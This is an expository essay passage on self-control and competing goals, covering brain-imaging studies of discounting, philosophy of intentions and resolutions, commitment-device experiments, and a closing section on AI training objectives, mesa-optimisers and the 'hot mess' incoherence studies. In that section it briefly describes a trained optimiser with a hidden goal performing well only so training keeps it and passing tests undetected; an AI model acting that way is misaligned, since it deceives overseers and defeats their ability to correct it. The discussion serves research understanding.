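A brain-imaging experiment in 2004 seemed to find separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards, which a dieter has to choose between. Samuel McClure, David Laibson and two colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and were at least two weeks apart. In some choices the earlier payment was available that day, and in others both were delayed.

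The ventral striatum and several areas near the middle of the brain were more active when one payment was available that day than when both came later. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active in every choice, whatever the delay. When people turned down money that day for the later payment, these prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the first group. The researchers linked the first group to β, the present bias in Laibson's earlier model, and the second to δ, the model's ordinary discounting.

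*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people who chose between amounts of juice or water with delays of minutes. This answers the objection that people can't consume money in a scanner, but not an objection to the comparison itself.

People usually value a payment more when it is available today. Suppose a woman has a present-bias factor of 0.6 and values any delayed payment at 60% of its amount. If she can choose between $20 today and $30 in two weeks, the options are worth $20 and $18 to her, a total of $38. If both payments come two weeks later, they are worth $12 and $18, a total of $30. A brain area that responded to total value would therefore be more active in the first choice, even if it did not respond specifically to immediate rewards.

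If a system responds only to immediate rewards, its activity should not change when the immediate payment stays the same and the delayed one varies. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007, with $20 as the immediate payment. They found that activity in the ventral striatum and nearby medial areas rose with the value each person placed on the delayed payment, as inferred from that person's choices. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* lists ten participants for this experiment, an even smaller sample than in the study Kable and Glimcher challenged.

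Kable and Glimcher's result weakens the claim that these areas form an impulsive system that ignores later rewards, but it doesn't show that only one system produces the choice. The areas might carry a combined value to which several systems have already contributed. Even a single value signal wouldn't guarantee consistent choices, since it may include a present bias.

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) scanned dieters as they rated foods for taste and health and then chose what to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the lower middle of the forehead, reflected both taste and health in people who usually refused tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in people who usually gave in. An area at the side of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity correlated with activity in the ventromedial area.

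The experiment fits at least two interpretations. A deliberate system may control an impulsive one, or a single evaluation may give health more weight in some people than in others, with the side area helping to set that weight. Neither group had separate value signals for the supposed deliberate and impulsive selves. The correlation between activity in the two areas doesn't show that one controls the other, because a third area may drive both.

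*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reviews the literature and finds no agreement on what each brain region contributes to choices between earlier and later outcomes. Brain stimulation can help show whether changing activity in a region also changes what people choose. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports stimulating the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the side of the brain, and concludes that it helps people wait by strengthening their focus on their own future. On that account, people can become more patient because the later reward seems more real to them, without anything having to suppress an impulse.

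### Chasing two prey at once

In most of these experiments, people choose one option and reject another, but in daily life they can also pursue several things at once. *Neural basis of compositional control* (Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which players use a joystick to chase two fleeing squares, called prey. The two prey are worth different numbers of points in some trials and the same number in others. More valuable prey move faster. A trial ends when the player catches one or after 20 seconds.

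Nineteen epilepsy patients played the game while electrodes, which doctors had implanted to monitor their seizures, recorded individual neurons. Fifty healthy people also played, without recordings. The researchers assumed that each player has one controller for each prey and that a "meta-controller" sets the balance between them:

joystick movement = w × (movement for the more valuable prey) + (1 − w) × (movement for the other)

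If w is 0.75, and one controller would push the joystick 8 units up while the other would push it 8 units right, the player pushes it 6 units up and 2 units right.

Players both blended their goals and switched between them. They spent 36 to 43 per cent of the time in a blended state, with w between 0.15 and 0.85, and mostly pursued one prey the rest of the time. The researchers analysed more than 6,000 rapid switches from one prey to the other. Baylor College of Medicine's announcement of the research, *Beyond yes or no*, emphasises the blending, describing a brain that blends its goals continuously instead of simply switching between them.

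Players don't seem to have switched to whichever prey was nearest at the moment. On average, the prey they switched to was no closer than the one they abandoned. They also became less likely to switch the longer they had pursued the same prey.

Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex changed their firing before a switch. In the last tenth of a second before it, some of this change remained after the researchers had allowed for distance and other features of the chase. Before a switch, they could identify its direction from activity in this region about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing. From activity in the hippocampus, better known for its role in memory, they could do so only afterwards. The researchers interpret the anterior cingulate cortex as part of the meta-controller. Together with the mouse experiment, these results make it more plausible that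 the region helps to change plans, but recordings alone can't show that its activity caused the switches.

The weights are estimates. In simulations where Chericoni and colleagues knew the true value of w at every moment, their estimates correlated with it at 0.57 on average. They also compared the blended model with two alternatives, one in which players pursue only one prey at a time and one in which a single controller combines information about both. The blended model received an average probability of 84 per cent, which shows only that it did better than those two alternatives.

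A player could blend the two pursuits even if she had only one objective, such as scoring points. Suppose one prey is 3 units to the left and 4 ahead, and the other is 3 to the right and 4 ahead, so both are 5 away. If she moves 4 units straight ahead, she will be 3 away from each. If she moves 4 units towards the left one, she will be 1 away from it but about 5.5 from the other. When she doesn't know which will be easier to catch, going straight ahead keeps both within reach. Chericoni and colleagues themselves present the blend as a way to approximate a single optimisation problem that is too hard to solve directly.

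The game therefore supports the idea that a brain can divide one task between several controllers and adjust their weights. It is weaker evidence about a person whose aims conflict, because catching one prey never required a player to give up something she had resolved to protect, and the players' pay didn't depend on their scores.

### Two functions instead of two systems

Theories with an impulsive and a deliberate system usually describe the first as fast, automatic, effortless and often emotional, and the second as slow, controlled, effortful and reasoned. In 2018, the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that researchers had not shown that these properties go together. An experienced driver who sees a red light, for example, brakes quickly and with little effort, which fits the first system. But her braking is also goal-directed and controlled, which fits the second, because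 she brakes to avoid a crash and can keep herself from braking if an ambulance is behind her.

Herrmann-Pillath (2019), in *From dual systems to dual function*, argues that a causal explanation of behaviour in terms of two systems would have to specify the behaviour to explain, the boundaries of the mechanism, its parts, how they are organised and how they produce the behaviour over time. He thinks two-system theories in economics do not meet this standard. Their supporters sometimes say the systems are only a metaphor, but also assign them to particular parts of the brain.

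He proposes speaking of two functions instead. A brain may need to respond quickly to some events and slowly to others without having a fast part and a slow part. This view fits Daw's finding of both kinds of estimate in one region. It fits the mouse experiment less well, because planning depended on a region that simple repetition did not need. The two findings are compatible if planning and habit share some but not all of their machinery.

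Herrmann-Pillath also suggests that economists like two-system theories because they help justify paternalistic policies. If a person has a rational self and an irrational one, a government that steers her away from cake can claim to be helping the self that counts. It is harder to justify the intervention as being for her own sake if she is a single agent who wants different things at different times. This may explain why two-system theories are popular, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

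Another objection is to the assumption, made by many theories, that automatic responses come first and deliberate goals sometimes override them. *Toward a goal-directed explanation of suboptimal behavior* (2019), a talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris, proposed instead that a goal-directed process usually controls behaviour. On this view, people often act badly because they make a mistake in pursuing a goal or because another goal wins. The people who kept pressing for a snack they could eat later are an example. If the dieter is another, she eats the cake because she wants to enjoy it or feel less tired, rather than out of habit.

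### The dispute over a common scale of value

A popular theory is that the brain chooses between competing goals by assigning every option a value on a common scale, which lets it compare cake with health or money with rest. Benjamin Hayden, who jointly supervised the research on the prey game, and the neuroscientist Yael Niv have argued that the brain may not compute such values at all. It could learn directly which action to take in a situation, or compare options by simpler methods. Either could produce choices that a utility function describes well, and a brain signal that correlates with value might reflect something else that changes with value.

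Suppose a woman is choosing between $20 today and $30 in a month. She could work out what each offer is worth to her and take the better one. Or she could compare the amounts and the delays separately and ask whether $10 more is worth a month's wait. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* fitted both methods to people's choices. For choices about time, the two methods' predictions of how strongly people preferred an option had an average correlation of 0.66, so brain activity that matches one method will often match the other too.

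The difference matters for consistency. Suppose a woman compares amounts and delays separately and ignores differences in delay of less than a week. Offered $20 today, $22 in five days or $24 in ten days, she prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each adds $2 for a delay she ignores. But when she compares the first with the third, she notices the ten-day delay and prefers the first because an extra $4 isn't enough to make up for it. Her preferences are cyclic, although she has no competing selves and always wants more money sooner. Assigning each offer a fixed value would have prevented the cycle.

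The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav takes the opposite view to Hayden and Niv. In a talk that Hadi (2026) describes in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, he argued that a single kind of value, affect, drives all motivated behaviour. Affect here means how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel, and it includes mild feelings as well as strong emotions. In his account, people imagine a few outcomes of what they could do next and move towards those they expect to feel better.

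Shenhav argues that two independent value systems would need a third thing to decide between them, which would raise the same problem again. This objection is strong if the third thing is an inner judge whose own standards are unexplained, but weaker if it is a simple rule, such as following the stronger push or adding scores with fixed weights. Even then, the scores need to be comparable.

On his account, the dieter's intention and her desire for cake are both feelings about expected outcomes. She eats the cake when she expects more pleasure than regret, not because emotion has overridden reason. What she expects to feel can also depend on which outcomes come to mind. Shenhav describes an "affective cliff", such as the embarrassment a person would expect if she thought of walking out during a talk. At breakfast, the dieter may imagine how disappointed she will be if she eats the cake. If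 at nine she thinks only about the taste, eating it will rank higher than abstaining on the same scale of value.

This makes the hypothesis flexible, perhaps too flexible. According to Hadi, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether it was just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav replied that people don't need to learn the value of every action in advance, because they can evaluate a few outcomes as they go. He also predicts that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexes and deliberate choices. An experiment could test this by devaluing a reward and then having people respond under time pressure. If a person still responds for the reward when rushed, even though she already expects it to feel bad, a habit that ignores outcomes explains her behaviour better. If the unpleasant outcome hasn't come to mind yet, Shenhav's explanation could still hold. To distinguish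 these cases, an experimenter would need to measure what she expects before she has time to report it.

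## Intentions and self-control in everyday life

On Shenhav's account, whether the dieter eats the cake depends on which outcomes come to mind at nine. Those thoughts would affect her choice less if she treated the question as settled at breakfast. Some philosophers think intentions settle questions in this way, which would let a person act coherently over time without working out the best action again at each moment.

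### Deciding once

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that there is often little time to deliberate at the moment of action. The other is that people have to coordinate their plans with each other and with the rest of their own lives. His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to decide how to get to the airport, and the intention helps to limit his options. Because he is meeting a friend that afternoon, he can't take the afternoon limousine and only has to compare a cab with a bus.

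An intention can't do this if its owner keeps reconsidering it. Suppose a woman prefers the theatre to a concert but, like the noisy maximiser, misjudges the comparison one time in five. If she decides once and sticks to it, she goes to the theatre on 80 per cent of evenings. If she decides at home, again at the bus stop and again outside the theatre, all three decisions agree on only 52 per cent of evenings (0.8³ + 0.2³). On the other 48 per cent she changes direction at least once. Her last decision is no more reliable than her first, so she still ends up at the theatre on 80 per cent of evenings, but spends more on bus fares.

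New information makes the matter harder. Suppose she hears, on her way to the play, about a string quartet she would enjoy more. If the quartet is better by 2, but rethinking the evening and rearranging it with a friend would make her worse off by 3, she does best not to reconsider, even though she would change her mind if she did. If the quartet is better by 5, she does better to reconsider.

She can't tell which case she is in without doing some of the reconsidering she hopes to avoid. Bratman answers that people rely on habits, such as ignoring small price differences but stopping to think when a plan becomes dangerous. If her habits serve her well in the long run, she is reasonable to follow them, even on an evening when stopping to think would have led to a better choice. But she has to reconsider an intention once she believes she can't carry it out, for example because the theatre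 has burnt down. Bratman also applies the argument only when she hasn't stopped to deliberate, because he wants to avoid worshipping rules for their own sake. He suspects that a less restricted version may suit the design of artificial planners with limited resources.

This kind of coherence differs from the consistency that a utility function describes. The woman goes to the play because she had already planned to, although without a plan she would have chosen the quartet. She is using her limited time well, and her goal of an enjoyable evening has not changed, but an observer who recorded only which performance she attended might think her preferences had reversed between one evening and another.

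### Resolutions and when to drop them

Saving effort doesn't explain why the dieter should refuse the cake, because she has plenty of time to reconsider. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton explains such cases using resolutions, which are intentions a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat, which isn't the same as acting against one's judgement. Someone who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to do so acts against his judgement without being weak-willed, unlike someone who keeps vowing to stop and giving in. By this definition, the dieter can be weak-willed even if she sincerely says at nine that the cake is worth it tonight.

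Holton argues that people keep resolutions through willpower, which he considers a faculty separate from desire. In his example, a smoker might resist a cigarette because she strongly desires to be resolute, or because she believes, as in Ainslie's bargaining, that smoking this one means she will never stop. On both explanations, she acts on her strongest desire. Holton objects that keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle, and that people who act against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. But this effort can be real without a separate faculty. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, resisting also lowers utility, and a single maximisation takes that loss into account.

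In his later work, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let that first intention be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) finds a similar problem if the second part is a desire, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. The objection is strong if the second intention has to outweigh those reasons once the person is reconsidering, but weaker if it keeps her from reconsidering. On that view, a dieter whose judgement would change if she reconsidered stays consistent by not reconsidering, which means that for a few minutes she isn't optimising.

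This could also protect foolish resolutions. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. Carrying on would be stubborn rather than strong-willed. An agent therefore needs a test for when to give up a resolution, and in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* Holton disagrees with Bratman about what that test should be.

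Bratman appeals to later regret to explain when a person has reason to carry out an intention. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and whether she gets the money will be settled before the afternoon. She wouldn't regret leaving the toxin alone, so she has no reason to carry out the intention. The dieter would probably regret eating the cake, so she has a reason to keep her intention to refuse it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that the appeal to regret gives a compelling solution to the puzzle. It works less well when a person's future feelings are hard to predict, or when she would regret either choice.

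### Why goals are stubborn

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton with Niv and O'Reilly, reviews experiments suggesting that people protect their goals even when nobody is tempting them. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others learned only afterwards. The second group tended to keep their goal after learning this, although they hadn't yet invested anything in it, so a reluctance to waste past investments can't explain their persistence.

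People are also selective about which information makes them give up a goal. In another experiment, participants worked towards a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently. Suppose the chosen goal is worth 10 and the best alternative 8. The alternative moves ahead by 3 if the chosen goal falls to 5 or if the alternative rises to 13. Ignoring the costs of switching, a simple maximiser would switch in both cases. Participants responded more to a fall in the value of their own goal than to an equal rise in the value of another, and the longer they had been pursuing a goal, the more they ignored the alternatives. More committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the other goals.

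Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness can be useful in everyday life even if it lowers people's scores in an experiment. It saves effort, much as Bratman says, and it motivates people when the reward is distant or abstract. A footballer may play for the exercise and the company, but during the match it is easier to aim at scoring. Stubbornness may also shield a goal from short-term rewards. Someone who has decided to cook lasagne may walk past a takeaway without noticing it, and may want it less if she does notice. The review cites an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball".

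The evidence for shielding is weaker than the evidence for persistence. Recognising a word more slowly is very different from walking past a takeaway, and the review itself calls the subject relatively unexplored. Shielding can also be too strong. If a person stops comparing goals once she has picked one, it is hard to see how she could abandon it when it is failing. The review suggests that she might check her progress against a stored standard, as an animal leaves a patch of food when it yields less than the local average. She could then notice that her studies were going badly without repeatedly comparing them with basketball. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, people who were better at disengaging from goals generally had less stress and greater wellbeing, but among people at risk of depression, disengagement was associated with more depressive symptoms.

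### A week of desires

These theories assume that people often want things that conflict with their plans. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, measured how often this happens. They gave BlackBerry devices to adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, and signalled them seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it and how far it conflicted with their goals. The final sample of 205 people had an average age of 25, and about three quarters were university students. They responded to 92 per cent of the signals and reported 7,827 desires.

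Fifty-three per cent of the desires didn't conflict with any goal. People tried to resist 42 per cent of all desires and acted on 48 per cent. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17 per cent of those they did. When people tried to resist, the estimated chance of giving in rose with the strength of the desire, from 11 per cent for the weakest to only 26 per cent for those they had rated "irresistible".

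The difference between 70 and 17 per cent probably overstates what resistance achieves. Nobody assigned people to resist, so they may have tried mainly when they expected to succeed. Memory could exaggerate the difference too. Suppose a person tries to resist 100 desires and gives in to 40, but later feels that she never really tried in 20 of those 40 cases. She will report resisting 80 desires and giving in to 20 of them, a failure rate of 25 per cent instead of 40. Some people may also have given in after sending their report, which would make resistance look more successful than it was.

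Another difficulty is that participants rated the conflict only after saying whether they had acted on the desire. Someone who had just eaten a biscuit might play down its conflict with her diet, or feel guilty and exaggerate it. The ratings also don't show whether two subsystems were competing, because a person with a single evaluation of her options could still report that a nap would conflict with finishing an essay. Finally, the researchers did not record plans in advance, so a person who gave in had not necessarily broken one.

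When people had drunk a lot, trying to resist a desire lowered their chance of acting on it only from 66 to 55 per cent, but they reported more conflict than sober people did. If alcohol had simply persuaded them that the desire was worth satisfying, we would expect them to report less conflict. Their answers are consistent with giving in while still thinking they shouldn't. However, the comparison rests on few cases, because participants were sober about 92 per cent of the time.

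### Resisting temptation or meeting less of it

Hofmann and colleagues found that people who score high on self-control questionnaires reported weaker desires and less conflict. They resisted their desires slightly less often than other people, and no more successfully. To check whether these people were just describing the same desires more favourably, the researchers asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each kind of desire is for an average person. People with high self-control reported kinds of desire that the outsiders rated somewhat less problematic, although the correlation was small (−0.20). In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel (2026) cites this work in questioning the common view that such people are unusually good at resisting desires. *The fable of state self-control* (2024) argues that the trait's benefits come from something other than self-control in the moment.

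In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht followed students for longer to see who reached their goals. In September, 159 first-year students at McGill University each listed four goals for the semester, such as improving their health or learning French. Three weeks later, they answered questions on their phones up to five times a day for a week. The researchers measured temptation by multiplying the strength of a desire by its conflict with the student's goals, and effortful self-control by asking how hard the student had tried to resist. At the end of the semester, 107 students rated their progress.

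Students who experienced more temptation made less progress on their goals, and how hard they tried to resist made no detectable difference. They also felt more mentally exhausted when they were tempted, even after the researchers controlled for resistance, and this exhaustion statistically accounted for part of the link between temptation and poor progress. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht conclude that removing temptations is a better way to reach a goal than increasing self-control.

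That recommendation goes further than the results. Students who faced more temptation made less progress than other students, but each student's progress was no better on the goals that met with less temptation than on her other goals. We might expect such a difference if temptation itself were holding students back. Some other trait might make a student both easily tempted and slow to progress. The standardised estimate for temptation was −0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero. A third of the students didn't report their progress, and the rest rated their own.

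Trying hard is also an odd measure of success at resisting, because a student who tries very hard and gives in scores higher than one who refuses easily. The researchers say that most of their results were similar when they counted successful resistance instead. People may also try hardest when temptation is strongest, which would hide any benefit of effort. Together, the two studies give better reason to doubt that good self-control consists mainly of winning inner struggles than to think that resistance never helps.

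### Paying for fewer options

People who foresee a temptation can also restrict their later choices, as the sophisticated agents in economic models do. Willingness to do this is better evidence of conflict over time than regret is. People regret many choices they would make again with the same information, such as a sensible bet that lost. Regret also comes after the event, and people can express it without giving anything up. Someone who accepts a commitment gives up an option beforehand, which a person who expected to keep her plan would normally have no reason to do.

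Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested demand for commitment at a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 current and former clients a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients, or 28 per cent, opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. A client may also have wanted to protect her money from relatives who would ask for it, which would be a conflict with other people rather than with herself.

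In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit money for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got the money back; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and a difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points (3/0.11). About two thirds of those who signed up still failed and lost their deposits.

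A commitment to use a phone less can be much milder. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. They weren't paid to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits tight enough to constrain them. Access to the limits cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Using a model with present bias and habit formation, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

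### Commitments made by mistake

A person may sign a contract to please a friendly bank employee or because she misunderstands the terms, so her signature is not always good evidence that she expects to be tempted. This problem is especially serious when few people sign. If 90 people in 100 don't want a contract but one in ten of them accepts it anyway, there will be nine signatures from them alone. The contract may still change what these people do, because they would lose money if they broke it. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the people who signed had a conflict to begin with.

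Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for such mistakes among 1,248 gym members. They offered some contracts that penalised people for going to the gym too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. Someone worried about her laziness has reason to accept the first kind but hardly ever the second. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, demand for the contracts fell. If people were signing because they knew they would be tempted, demand should have risen.

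People who know they need help with self-control can also underestimate how much they need. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John let people in the Philippines choose a regular savings plan and the penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of clients broke their plans and paid the penalty. Many had apparently chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

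The gym results make any single acceptance weak evidence, but they don't rule out a real demand for commitment. An experimenter can test for it by offering the opposite contract, charging a small price or seeing whether people renew a contract after experiencing it. The phone limits pass a version of the last test. Participants who had set a limit by mistake or to please the researchers could loosen it for the following day, yet on average the limits kept reducing phone use over twelve weeks.

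## Evidence from artificial systems trained on one objective

An artificial system trained on one objective may not contain that objective, which belongs to the training process. A company can write down its standard once and apply it unchanged millions of times, whereas people set limits on their phones because they expect to judge differently at midnight than they did at breakfast. But applying a fixed standard in training does not guarantee that the finished system will pursue one goal consistently.

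### What training selects

Numbers called parameters determine a neural network's behaviour, and training usually means searching for parameter values that score well on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that does this search the base optimiser. If the resulting network also chooses its actions by searching for ones that score well on an objective, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the base optimiser's.

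Suppose engineers train a delivery robot by keeping whichever settings deliver the most parcels. This might produce a robot that follows a list of habits, such as turning left at the bakery, or one that plans by comparing how soon each route would reach the next doorstep. On the usual streets, both make the same deliveries. If the road by the bakery closes, the first robot drives up to the barrier every morning, while the second finds a detour. Training selected both robots for delivering parcels, but only the second explicitly optimises anything. Its objective is to reach doorsteps, so it might set off without any parcels.

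Selection by an objective can leave traces in behaviour even when nothing inside the system is searching. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. In half of them they calculated a best policy for randomly chosen rewards, and in the other half they used a random policy. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was that optimised policies stayed in the same state less often. Each policy was only a table with one action for each state, so the optimised policies did no searching themselves.

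Training may not follow one fixed objective. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein points out in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that reinforcement learning often relies on outdated data and on several models that train one another. After training, people use the system for tasks to which the training objective no longer applies. For example, a network trained to predict the next word may be used to answer customers' complaints.

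### Subsystems with their own goals

A system that optimises one objective may still contain parts that don't. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers agents that are smaller than the world they act in and made of the same kind of parts as everything else. It calls the problem of preventing those parts from working at cross purposes "subsystem alignment" and traces it to subgoals, pointers and search.

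Subgoals arise because an agent often has to divide a task. An agent that builds houses might leave the staircase to a subsystem that judges only stairs. Suppose this subsystem rates a grand staircase at 9 and a plain one at 6, but the grand one takes up so much space that the value of the bedrooms falls from 8 to 3. The subsystem recommends the grand staircase, even though the house is worth 12 with it and 14 with the plain one. The agent could give the subsystem the whole goal, but the subsystem would then have to design the whole house, which defeats the purpose of dividing the task.

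A pointer refers a subsystem back to the main goal without giving it the whole goal. But the subsystem may learn to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing its job instead of doing it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent in which one subsystem tries to form accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its own success. The second can raise its score by changing the world or by fooling the first. They admit that this design isn't particularly realistic, but they use it to argue that an agent shouldn't depend on its subsystems being equally powerful.

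When engineers don't know how to solve a problem, they can search a large space of programs for one that works, and that program may itself be an optimiser, a subsystem that nobody planned. A search for something that makes good pizza might find a system whose goals are kneading dough and chopping ingredients. These simpler goals are useful because the new optimiser would gain nothing by repeating the original search, but they work only while kneading and chopping lead to good pizza. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things.

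These arguments show that training a system on a single objective doesn't guarantee that its subsystems will share that objective, but they don't establish how often trained networks contain subsystems with other goals. They also suggest that some tests could mislead. An optimiser with a different goal might do well on the training objective only so that the training process keeps it, and during testing it would look just like a system with the intended goal.

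### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He observed that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage themselves.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 acquaintances who had backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

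The average rankings supported the hypothesis that smarter entities are less coherent. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models, the entities that one group of raters considered smarter were generally the ones that the other group considered less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence were often very different.

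Part of the reason may be that the question about coherence combined three properties: how well an entity's behaviour fits the optimisation of one fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can score high on one of these and low on another. For example, a charity may run schools, clinics and a theatre without any of them getting in the way of the others. A rater who concentrated on the single utility function might rank it near the bottom, while one who concentrated on self-defeating behaviour might rank it near the top, and the average of their ranks wouldn't measure either property.

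Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that people may understand fewer of a clever animal's actions, so crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so to us. He describes the survey as a pilot with only suggestive results. It matters today mainly because it led to an attempt to measure models' behaviour directly.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced opinions with repeated tests. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

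error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software.

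The measure is easiest to interpret for software. Short programs called unit tests check each repair, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a particular test in 80 per cent of its runs, its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent. For any single unit test, the measure equals the pass rate. Over many unit tests, it is roughly the chance that another run would pass a test that this run failed, so trying again would often help when the value is high.

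For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with squared errors.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

On science questions and software repair, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues report the same pattern for safety questions, although for the multiple-choice version they show only the question sets with noticeable trends.

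Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the higher incoherence.

The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers doesn't show that the reasoning causes the variation. If a model misreads a question at the start, it may take longer to reach any answer, and it can misread the question in many ways. The long runs would then disagree more even if the extra reasoning did no harm. In the only comparison where the researchers changed the amount of reasoning themselves, error-incoherence fell slightly with a larger reasoning budget for every model except Sonnet 4.

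Averaging several answers to the same question also helped. With o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder to do with actions, because an agent usually can't repeat an action such as deleting a file and average the results.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3 models but not for Llama 3. Hägele and colleagues summarise the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a much weaker claim than the hot mess theory's prediction that smarter agents would be less coherent.

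### Teaching a network to imitate an optimiser

The same paper includes an experiment on networks that learned to copy an explicit optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions by taking downhill steps of a fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each with 4,096 steps, and trained networks to predict the next step from the current position. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and wrote each step out digit by digit, much as a language model writes text. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

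Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Here, however, the variance came from differences between starting points. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so they took the same path every time they started from the same point. For example, if a valley's lowest point is at 0, a network that always stops 1 unit too early ends at −1 when it starts on the left and at +1 when it starts on the right. The average of these end points is exactly right, so the network's error-incoherence is 100 per cent, although it makes the same mistake every time.

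Even a perfect copy of the optimiser would keep stepping over the lowest point instead of settling there, because its steps never get shorter. Nearly all of its small remaining error would count as variance.

The experiment shows that a network can learn an optimiser's individual steps without reliably following its whole path. It is weak evidence about how soon networks acquire goals, because the networks learned to copy steps, and their training did not require them to represent the height of the surface or to compare one step with another.

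### How a better model can score worse

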